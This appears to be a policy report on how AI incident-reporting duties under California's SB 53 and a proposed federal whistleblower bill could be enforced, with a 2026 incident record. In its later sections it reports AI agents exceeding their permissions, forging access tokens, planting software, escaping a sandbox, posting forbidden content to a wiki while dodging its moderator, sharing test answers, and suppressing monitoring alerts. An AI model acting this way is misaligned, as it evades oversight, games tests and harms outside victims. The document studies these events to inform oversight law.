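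California's Supreme Court has let plaintiffs use the state's Unfair Competition Law to sue over violations of a statute they could not enforce directly. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), it allowed claims based on a federal banking law even though Congress had repealed that law's private right of action. A private plaintiff could seek an injunction or her money back, but not the civil penalty, which only the Attorney General can seek. She must have lost money or property as a result of the violation, so a member of the public without such a loss could not sue. Oakland could perhaps recover what it paid for the model, but not the cost of the accident.

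District attorneys and some city attorneys can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law for up to $2,500 per violation, even if they have suffered no loss themselves. A developer would certainly object that this bypasses the Attorney General's exclusive role. If the objection failed, a city that distrusted the Attorney General's judgement could bring its own case, though the penalty for one missed report would be trivial.

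California's Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA) lets employees sue for penalties over breaches of the Labor Code, with most of the money going to the state. SB 53's whistleblower provisions are in the Labor Code, so an employee could perhaps use PAGA against a company that never told its safety staff of their right to report. At PAGA's default penalty of $100 per employee per pay period, a company with 40 such staff and 26 pay periods a year would owe at most $104,000 a year. An employee could not use PAGA to make a company file an incident report, because that duty is in the Business and Professions Code, which PAGA doesn't cover.

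Investors can sue a company that misled them, but seldom for silence alone. The US Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that a pure omission does not violate the main rule against securities fraud, although a half-truth can. Shareholders can also sue directors who made no attempt to monitor a critical danger. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let such a suit proceed against the board of an ice-cream maker after a listeria outbreak killed three people. Any damages in such a suit would go to the company, not to an injured third party such as a hospital.

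The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. Once she has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of damage she suffered. It is uncertain whether the AI Act's duty to report incidents is such a requirement, since it concerns what the company tells the authorities and not how the product behaves. If Oakland were in Europe, its patient could use these rules to get the incident file, but the hospital could not, because only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive.

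## The case for relying on whistleblowers and publication

The Oakland hospital can sue over the developer's silence only if it learns that the developer already knew about the Fresno accident. The Attorney General has the same problem, since neither officials nor plaintiffs can act on an incident that nobody outside the company has heard of. A third group of reformers therefore treats the question of who may sue as secondary. They would start by protecting employees who know about incidents, and some would also pay them. Many also want companies to publish incidents and let outside evaluators work inside the company.

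The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* quotes a letter to Congress from 22 organisations, which said that insiders "rather than regulators" had been among the first to warn about the technologies they were building, often when the conduct was dangerous but not yet illegal. Legislators who hear about such conduct can change the law, even though an attorney general can't sue over it while it remains lawful.

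### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Employees who refused could lose their vested equity (shares or similar rights they had already earned). The agreement also barred signatories from disclosing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, put nearly $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after the press coverage. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

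In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- not to forbid criticism of the company over risks, or punish it by taking away equity;
- to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
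- to let current and former staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against staff who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

The signatories also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. SB 53 has since closed part of that gap for safety staff in California. The fourth commitment goes furthest, and no American AI law clearly includes it.

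The Institute for Law and AI thinks the controversy over OpenAI's exit paperwork helped persuade lawmakers that they needed new legislation. Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Altman about the agreements and later drafted a federal bill. Karl Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that advises people working at frontier AI companies. In July 2026 it published model standards in *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026). They cover whom a law should protect, where people should be able to report, and what agencies should have to do.

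### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would forbid employers to retaliate against current and former employees and independent contractors for whistleblowing. It has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so it would cover a start-up or a hospital that uses AI as well as a frontier developer.

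The bill would protect three kinds of information:

- **a security lapse** that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology;
- **a violation of federal law** connected with developing, deploying or using AI;
- **a failure to respond appropriately** to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The whistleblower would need only a reasonable belief that her information fits one of these descriptions. She could take it to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to deal with the problem, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member of Congress. Listing members of Congress would remove the doubt under SB 53 about whether an individual member counts as a federal authority. The bill would not protect her if she went to a journalist.

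The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court said that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen and how serious it would be. The standard has no minimum number of deaths, so an engineer who feared that a model would kill ten people could meet it, even though that number is below SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk.

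The bill would help less with a missed incident report. The duty to report comes from state law, so breaching it is not in itself a violation of federal law. An engineer in the Fresno case would have to argue that the company failed to respond appropriately to a danger. Her argument would be good if the company left the same model running in other hospitals. If the company shut the model down everywhere within an hour but hid the accident, it could say that it had dealt with the danger.

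#### From complaint to court

A whistleblower who suffered retaliation would first complain to the US Department of Labor. The bill uses the procedure of an aviation whistleblower law, whose burdens of proof are much like SB 53's. If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, and she has not caused the delay in bad faith, she could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury.

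Under the aviation law, a person has only 90 days to file the initial complaint, and the bill does not change this. The six-year limit often mentioned in accounts of the bill applies to the lawsuit. An engineer fired on 4 December 2026 would have until 4 March 2027 to file her complaint. If she filed on 4 January and the department reached no decision, she could sue after 3 July.

An employee who won would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. If she earned $300,000 a year and spent a year out of work, the doubled pay alone would be $600,000. Her employer could not use a contract to waive these rights or force her into arbitration before she sought relief, whereas SB 53 permits arbitration agreements.

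#### The defence bill and the September attempt

The U.S. Senate referred Grassley's bill, S. 1792, to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress passes almost every year. Sayidali and colleagues therefore considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. They credit it with extending protection to contractors, but S. 1792 as introduced already covers independent contractors.

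The defence bill then stalled in the Senate. On 14 July a motion to begin debating it won 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 needed, because Democrats objected to President Trump's military actions involving Iran and to the bill's cost, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House passed its own version eight days later. Cooper and Burke (2026) still had to use a Senate committee's version when they compared the two chambers' texts in mid-October in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, so the full Senate had evidently not voted on the whistleblower amendment by then.

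In late September Grassley tried to pass the separate bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still pending on 5 November, so the attempt failed.

By early December the protections had not become law. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the defence bill's future uncertain, and Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that lawmakers were still circulating text on chip exports for the final version. Lawmakers could still add the whistleblower protections to that version. Otherwise S. 1792 will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and Coons or another supporter would have to reintroduce it.

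### What the bill's supporters would change

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said on *A Right to Warn*, a Lawfare podcast episode, that the bill's worst fault might be that it doesn't go far enough. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, propose the most detailed amendments. They would delete the words about a "failure to appropriately respond", which they have not found in any other federal whistleblower law. As they read it, an employee would have to establish both that there was a danger and that the company responded inadequately, and a company could defend itself by pointing to a cosmetic response. The burden may be lighter than they fear, because the employee needs only a reasonable belief. Still, deleting the phrase would remove an argument that companies are sure to use.

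They would also protect reports about breaches of state AI laws, so the bill would clearly cover a whistleblower who reports a failure to make a filing required by SB 53. They would expressly protect reports to state regulators and attorneys general too.

Sayidali and colleagues worry most about agreements that silence people in advance. The AI bill would stop a company from enforcing such an agreement against a whistleblower, but only after she had come forward. An employee who is still deciding whether to come forward may not know that her agreement is unenforceable. The bill has no equivalent of the SEC's power to punish a company merely for imposing such an agreement. The SEC brought a record number of these cases in fiscal 2024, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty.

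Equity is another gap. AI companies pay many employees partly in shares that cannot easily be sold, and courts have not settled whether lost pay includes shares an employee has not yet fully earned. The engineer who wins $600,000 in doubled pay might therefore recover nothing for $2 million in lost equity. Sayidali and colleagues propose adding one sentence to the bill to define taking away equity as unlawful retaliation.

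Gitau and colleagues also want to protect employees whose visas depend on their employer. They propose fines of up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. If a company acts against someone within 90 days of her report, they would presume retaliation unless the company proves otherwise. They also want court orders to protect whistleblowers while a case continues. The aviation procedure already lets the Department of Labor order a provisional return to work, so existing law may already fill part of that last gap.

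### Awards and qui tam suits

Neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 offers whistleblowers a financial reward. Some reformers think both should, because an employee who wins a retaliation claim may still have trouble finding another job in a small industry.

The SEC's whistleblower programme, which Congress created in 2010, is the usual model. A person who voluntarily gives the agency original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions over $1 million receives 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. The agency chooses the percentage, and people outside the company can qualify.

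Applying the SEC's percentages to the penalties for a hidden AI incident gives very different awards.

| Penalty collected | Award at 10 percent | Award at 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million: SB 53 maximum for one violation | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| $3 million: New York or Illinois maximum for a repeat violation | $300,000 | $900,000 |
| $10 million: SB 53 maximum before the September 2025 amendments | $1 million | $3 million |
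| $100 million: FRONTIER Act maximum after 100 days | $10 million | $30 million |

The largest possible award under SB 53 is about 15 percent of the nearly $2 million that Kokotajlo put at risk. Suppose an engineer sees an even chance that the Attorney General will collect the full penalty and give her 30 percent. Her expected award is $150,000, which would offset a 7.5 percent chance of losing $2 million in equity. If she thinks the risk is higher, reporting is not worth it financially. The penalty would have to reach about $6.7 million for a 30 percent share to equal $2 million.

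An exact copy of the SEC programme would pay nothing for a single SB 53 violation, because the SEC pays awards only when penalties exceed $1 million and SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation. California would need a lower threshold, and probably higher penalties. Unlike the engineer, Kokotajlo risked his equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement, not by reporting an incident. A rule protecting equity would help people in his position more than an award would.

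#### Suing in the government's name

A qui tam suit gives the whistleblower a larger role. Under the federal False Claims Act, a person who knows that someone has defrauded the government can file a case on its behalf. She files in secret, and the government has at least 60 days to investigate and decide whether to take over. She usually receives 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered if the government takes over, and 25 to 30 percent if she wins or settles the case without it. The defendant can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties.

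Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* attributes nearly $53 billion, about 70 percent of the government's civil fraud recoveries from 1987 to 2023, to whistleblowers' tips. The law firm represents whistleblowers, so it has a stake in programmes for them. Fraud also differs from AI incidents because it costs the government money, and a court can calculate that loss and triple it in damages.

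The False Claims Act could already apply to some hidden AI incidents. Brian Markus, a former cybersecurity director at the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, alleged that the company had won federal contracts while misrepresenting its compliance with security rules. The company settled for $9 million in 2022, and Markus received $2.61 million, or 29 percent. An employee of an AI company could bring a similar case if her employer hid an incident that a federal contract required it to disclose. She would have to show that the incident mattered to the government's decision to pay, and she would have no case if the company had no government customer.

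California could write a qui tam clause into SB 53. An employee with the incident file would be far better informed than a campaign group, and the Attorney General could still take over her case. But the clause would end the Attorney General's exclusive right to sue, so supporters of public enforcement would probably oppose it. Another difficulty is that False Claims Act cases can stay sealed for years, and other hospitals would hear nothing about the faulty model while an AI case was sealed.

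### Objections to relying on insiders

Companies worry about false and premature reports. An engineer may report an alarming log to the Attorney General before her colleagues discover that the model was running in a test. Investigators' questions would then distract the people trying to understand what happened. Awards could make this worse by encouraging people to report anything that might lead to a penalty. In fiscal 2024 the SEC received nearly 25,000 tips, and two people sent more than half of them.

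Supporters answer that retaliation laws protect only people who reasonably believe what they report, and that an award depends on the government winning its case. They add that a confidential report that turns out to be wrong need not damage the company's reputation. This is convincing about reputation but less so about workload, because two prolific tipsters would burden a state office with one or two AI lawyers much more than they would the SEC.

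The SEC's rules also address the objection that awards tempt employees to bypass the company's own channels, which can often fix a problem faster. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her report as made on the date she reported internally, and using the internal process can increase her award. Compliance staff and internal auditors usually have to wait 120 days after reporting internally before they can qualify for an award.

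The 120-day waiting period would work badly for AI incidents. The safety staff who investigate a model's behaviour are the people most likely to know about an incident, and their job is much like an internal auditor's, so the wait could apply to them. It would run far past California's 15-day reporting deadline. A legislature that copied the rule should shorten the wait to a few days, or drop it once the reporting deadline has passed.

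Companies also fear that whistleblowers will leak secrets, such as how a model evaded its controls or helped design a pathogen. Reporting to an official carries much less of this risk than going to the press, and the "Right to Warn" signatories accepted that staff should protect trade secrets. A law could limit protection to information that the recipient reasonably needs. For example, an engineer reporting that her employer missed a deadline would not need to hand over model weights.

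The more serious difficulty is that employees cannot report incidents that none of them has noticed. Koch, Turner and Scorah (2026) write in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI had failed to monitor its agents' reasoning, and that it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. As companies run more agents with less supervision, a growing share of incidents may have no human witness inside the company.

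### Making incidents public

Publication would reach people a confidential report does not. If the developer in the Fresno case had to publish a notice by day 15, the Oakland hospital would have 15 days to see it before its own accident. The warning would no longer depend on the Office of Emergency Services recognising the danger and finding a way to pass it on.

Public incident registers already exist for driverless cars. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, and it publishes the data with some details removed. Volunteers and international bodies also keep lists of AI incidents, but these lists rely mostly on news reports, so they can't reveal what a company has kept secret.

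A register for frontier models could give the developer's name, the date, the kind of incident and whether the danger had passed, while omitting technical details that an attacker might use. The House version of the defence bill would create a Defense Department programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, MeriTalk reports, but it would cover only the department's own systems.

Congress could also expose incidents without a new law. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups have put AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents on their oversight agenda. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena documents and question executives in public.

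#### Protecting people who go to the press

Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure when internal or external reporting has failed, when it would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. The EU's rules, described above, are similar.

American law already protects many government employees who go to the press. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, learned that his agency was cancelling marshals' overnight missions shortly after it had warned them of a possible hijacking plot. He complained to a supervisor and an official investigator without result, then told a reporter. Members of Congress protested, and the agency reversed its decision within 24 hours, but it later fired him. The US Supreme Court held in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015) that the whistleblower law did not exclude his disclosure from protection, because only a regulation,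 not a statute, had forbidden it.

An engineer at a private AI company who did what MacLean did would have no such protection under S. 1792. The difference is hard to justify by secrecy alone, since MacLean's information concerned aviation security. A company could argue that the public has a stronger claim to know what its own government is doing, but that argument is much weaker when the company's model endangers people who never chose to use it.

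#### Johnson's study of press releases

Some of the best evidence that publicity changes companies' behaviour comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a cutoff, about $40,000 in most regions. *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), by the economist Matthew Johnson, compares what happened after fines just above and just below this cutoff. Employers in the two groups had probably behaved much alike before they were fined, so any difference afterwards would be due mainly to the press release.

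Johnson looked at other workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometres of a fined employer. After a press release, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at these workplaces than at those near employers whose fines fell just below the cutoff. Injuries also fell. He estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. His evidence suggests that employers worried about how their own workers would respond.

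The study supports publishing AI incidents, though workplace safety is not a close match for AI. OSHA publicised violations that its inspectors had already found, but nobody inspects AI companies this way. The neighbours also faced inspections, so they couldn't lower their count of violations just by keeping quiet. An AI company that saw a rival suffer bad publicity might take more care, or it might hide its own incidents better. The findings about workers' reactions may apply to AI more easily, because skilled AI researchers can find another job and companies compete hard to recruit them.

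### Evaluators who work inside the company

An external evaluator with enough access could discover an incident without waiting for an employee to come forward. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two non-profits, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) and Redwood Research, examine its internal records. They published a report on the scale of the attack and the agents' behaviour. But OpenAI had already acknowledged the attack, and the evaluators described their investigation as brief.

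Embedded evaluators would have wider access for longer. On 12 September 2026, Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in expanding outside evaluators' access, and called "employee-like access" a great idea. An evaluator who could read the company's incident files and internal messages could notice on day 16 that nobody had filed a report. The voluntary White House Accord also calls for an outside auditor or evaluator.

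How useful embedded evaluators would be depends on their contracts. If the developer can forbid them to speak to the Attorney General, embedding them only increases the number of people who know about an incident and keep quiet. A good contract would let them report any incident to the authorities immediately and publish a summary after a fixed delay. It would also bar the developer from ending their access because of what they found.

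Gitau and colleagues would extend S. 1792 to anyone whose written agreement with a company gives them access to a non-public AI system or related safety information. They would also treat the developer as an employer if its contract lets it influence the evaluator's work. An evaluator whose access was cut off in retaliation could then bring a claim against the developer, even if it had never paid her. Congress and the courts have made similar extensions before. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that a federal law against retaliation at public companies also protects employees of their contractors.

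### OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, at the start of October, two days after it signed the Accord. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The company and the researchers disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

OpenAI says all three fired employees broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reported in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, the company said they had done so more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also said it remained committed to outside evaluation and agreed with the recommendations the three had made in a letter to its safety leaders. In an internal memo, an unnamed research leader said the company does not dismiss people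 for raising concerns.

The researchers say these reasons are a pretext. Korbak was the technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong and put nothing in writing. Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing its intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email, which she could still see because the company had not removed access she once needed for work. Koch and his co-authors write that she opened it by accident and reported it within minutes.

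Nobody outside the dispute can yet tell who is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and METR declined to comment. The researchers' accounts are specific, but the researchers and the company all have an interest in the outcome.

Existing law would probably not protect what Korbak and Balesni say they were punished for. The Institute for Law and AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code as the most important existing protection for employees at frontier AI companies. But neither that section nor SB 53 protects reports to an outside organisation such as METR. California employers can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason, so the researchers would need to connect their dismissals to a protected disclosure. If telling a manager that OpenAI was breaking SB 53 had contributed to either dismissal, the company would have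 to prove that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway. No public account describes such a report.

S. 1792 would not have changed much, because it protects people who assist an investigation by a government agency or Congress, but not one by a private non-profit. The amendments from Gitau and colleagues might have helped, because they would protect evaluators with written access agreements and anyone who lawfully helps them make a protected disclosure. Korbak could then have argued that he was helping METR's staff, though he would still have needed to show that METR was reporting a danger or a breach of law to a recipient covered by the bill.

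KJZZ's report does not mention any of the three filing a lawsuit or agency complaint. Such disputes often begin with private demands or agency complaints that the press does not cover, so the lack of coverage does not mean they have decided against a claim. If they have a claim under section 1102.5, they would usually have until about 1 October 2027 to complain to the Labor Commissioner.

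## Who finds out about incidents that companies do not report

In the best-known incident of 2026, the victim, Hugging Face, noticed that something had broken into its servers and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. Reformers who would rely on whistleblowers assume that a hidden incident usually stays hidden until an employee speaks up. If victims, researchers and reporters can usually find incidents without inside help, employees matter less; otherwise, every form of enforcement depends on them.

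### The incident record for 2026

The table covers the main cases in which AI agents reached systems that did not belong to their developer. The delay runs from the first day of the event to publication. Where only the month is known, the table gives the shortest possible delay. A dash marks a date that remains unclear.

| Case | Event | Company knew | Victim or authority told | Public learned | Who revealed it | Delay |
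|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 5 days; 10 days |
| German-language wiki (OpenAI) | From May | About 21 June, as researchers infer | European Commission, by 7 September | 4 September | Outside researchers, through Reuters | At least 96 days |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | — | — | 30 July | Anthropic | At least 91 days |
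| Meta's breakout | — | — | — | Days after OpenAI's disclosure | Meta | — |
| US government sites (OpenAI) | Summer | — | — | By 25 September | OpenAI | — |
| Outside chatbot (OpenAI) | 20 September | Within minutes | — | By 25 September | OpenAI | At most 5 days |
| Australian government websites (OpenAI) | — | — | — | By 16 November | Unclear | — |

Excluding the Australian case, the company discovered the incident first in four cases, the victim in one and outside investigators in one. Reuters published the investigators' findings but did not discover the incident. No employee was first in any of these cases.

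This count includes only incidents that surfaced, so it is a poor guide to how many stay hidden. It also tends to undercount incidents revealed by employees. Reports to the Attorney General's hotline are confidential, so a case that an engineer revealed there might never appear in a table like this one. All four of the company-first disclosures came after 21 July, when OpenAI's admission had already put every developer under scrutiny, so they are weak evidence of what companies do without that scrutiny.

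#### Hugging Face

KQED quoted Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July, which said the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting. The victim had therefore guessed that an AI system was involved, but it didn't know whose.

According to OpenAI's 37-page technical report, an alert on 19 July led its staff to investigate unusual activity in their own research network. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company about them. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials because of its own breach, which is how OpenAI discovered that it was the attacker.

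OpenAI's employees had seen parts of the problem much earlier. Its agents had been leaving notes for each other in a shared software store since mid-May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw them doing this and getting onto the internet without permission. That was 46 days before the main break-in and 56 days before OpenAI told the public. On 27 June a security alert went off, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that something had taken over the software store with administrator rights. OpenAI repaired some of the damage, told the software's maker about the flaw on 6 July, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

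OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood how significant the message board was. If that is right, nobody had decided to hide anything, and a whistleblower law could have helped only if someone on the internal team had realised how serious the notes were.

OpenAI asked two outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page report is the best account of how the agents cooperated, but it does not cover the warnings in May and June.

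#### The German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language site for programmers, about 25 years old and almost unused. OpenAI's agents were allowed to read the web but not write to it while they worked on timed research tasks. According to Mynavi News' *書き込み禁止のAIが外部Wikiに1万8000回投稿、人間が削除しても止まらず* (2026), the agents found they could post to the wiki through GET requests, which browsers normally use to fetch a page. They then used the site to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

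A moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and began deleting them. On 19 June the agents worked out that he was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they created backup pages with names starting with "ZZZ". He was removing about 100 pages a day while they added about 400. Activity collapsed on 22 June, a day after visits from 13 internet addresses linked to OpenAI.

The researchers infer from those visits that OpenAI had found out about the activity. If so, it knew 75 days before the public did. OpenAI has not said when it found out.

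Like Hugging Face, the moderator knew that something was wrong long before anyone could tell him who was behind it. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* reports that around half of the usernames on the site seemed to refer to OpenAI; one was "OpenAIResearcher". Yet nobody connected the posts to the company in public until late August, when Sydney Von Arx of the non-profit Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former trader, searched the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. Stan (2026) stresses in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that the two had no tip-off and no access to OpenAI's systems.

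Employees also played a part, but later. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. It acknowledged the incident on 5 September, the day after the Reuters story.

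The case is good evidence that outsiders can find an incident by themselves, but these outsiders were lucky. The agents wrote thousands of messages on a public website, many under names that pointed to their developer, and the discovery still took three months after the moderator first noticed them. When agents break into a private company, only the victim can read the logs that show it, and outsiders can find nothing when agents stay inside their developer's own network.

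#### What the companies disclosed themselves

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Meta disclosed a breakout at about the same time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government sites over the summer, according to the Associated Press.

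The chatbot case shows that a company can disclose an incident quickly. On 20 September an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but let the run continue for two more hours. OpenAI published an account within five days, while it was already under investigation and facing questions from Congress.

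The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the state's lawsuit of 16 November against OpenAI, alleges that the company recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By then OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents, according to IBTimes UK. On these figures, the public knew of about a third of them at most.

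No court has tested the allegations, and the 80 losses of control need not all be successful attacks. An agent reaching a web page it should not have seen might count as a loss of control. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman said that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge and that OpenAI had been open about it. If other developers have similar records, nobody outside those companies has a comparable figure.

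The number came out because a state official had the power to demand answers. But the official had a reason to ask only after the Hugging Face attack became public, and most of what OpenAI handed over was blog posts and redacted messages, according to the complaint quoted in CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026). U.S. Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI after the attack whether it knew of similar cases, but Ryan says the company refused to answer.

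### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The Institute for Law & AI, however, wrote in a commentary that it is "far from clear" whether the breach triggered mandatory disclosure. The disagreement concerns one of the four kinds of critical safety incident.

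The other three are easy to rule out. SB 53 counts the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody is known to have died or been injured. This excludes the attack even though OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, about 700 of which took part. The materialisation of a catastrophic risk requires harm on a scale that nobody has alleged. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five datasets of customer content, all apparently connected with the tests they were trying to pass.

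That leaves deception of the developer, which needs no victim. It has three elements, and each is open to argument.

The agents submitted a forged access token to OpenAI's software store and got back a valid one with administrator rights. They also planted their own software there under the name of a trusted file. A lawyer for the state would argue that these were deceptive techniques used against OpenAI to get around its controls. OpenAI could answer that the agents deceived only software, not a person. The state's argument seems stronger, since the statute refers to a developer's "controls or monitoring" and most of those are software.

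Whether the incident happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour depends on what "the behaviour" means. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The exemption applies if "the behaviour" means hacking, which OpenAI designed the test to elicit, but not if it means deceiving OpenAI in order to escape. The second reading fits the words better. Some of the earlier conduct also happened in ordinary training. The first agent to try to break out through the software store, on 8 May, was trying to fill in a spreadsheet.

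To establish **materially increased catastrophic risk**, the state would have to show that the deception revealed a greater chance of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. A court could decide this either way. OpenAI itself calls the agents' abilities "a critical shift in the security landscape". The agents broke into another company's working systems without anyone directing them, and under SB 53 an unsupervised cyberattack is one way a model can create catastrophic risk. But they were looking for test answers, the damage was small, and the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

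Snow's view deserves weight, but neither the Attorney General nor a court has to follow it, and his office only receives the reports. The caption of California's lawsuit cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53.

If the attack was reportable and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the report was due on 4 August. No public record shows that OpenAI filed one with Cal OES, but incident reports are exempt from records requests, so it may have done so. A missing report would have mattered little to the state, since OpenAI had publicly disclosed the attack on 21 July.

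A better candidate for the fourth kind of incident came later and drew less attention. According to the Associated Press's account of the lawsuit, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. These agents were working inside the company rather than being evaluated, and disabling a monitor is close to what the statute describes. The legal question would again be how much evidence of catastrophic risk the episode provided.

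### Silence that breaks no law

OpenAI's silence about the wiki was probably lawful in California. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was limited to a few weeks of a moderator's time. According to Reuters, some of the agents' messages discussed avoiding detection, although Mynavi News reports that the researchers found no malice or intent to conceal in the posts. Either way, sharing the answers to a research task is weak evidence of a risk of mass death. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events.

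On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, calls for such reports within 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents. Nolan attributes these deadlines to Article 55 of the AI Act, but the article does not contain them. If OpenAI knew on 21 June, the 15-day deadline would have been 6 July. Knowing whether the Commission heard by then or only after Reuters began asking questions would show how well the European duty works, but nobody has published the date.

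A company breaks the law if it misses a reporting deadline under SB 53, but not if it fails to report an alarming event below the threshold. The Attorney General can't penalise it for the second, and outsiders couldn't sue over it even if the legislature gave them a right to sue over missed reports. None of the cases in the table is a proven breach of SB 53's reporting duty. For the kind of incident that has happened so far, changing what companies must report would have made more difference than changing who may sue.

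California came close to a broader reporting duty before the September 2025 amendments narrowed SB 53's definition of an incident. A bill that applied to every loss of control would have covered the Hugging Face incident and probably the wiki incident, as the federal FRONTIER Act would.

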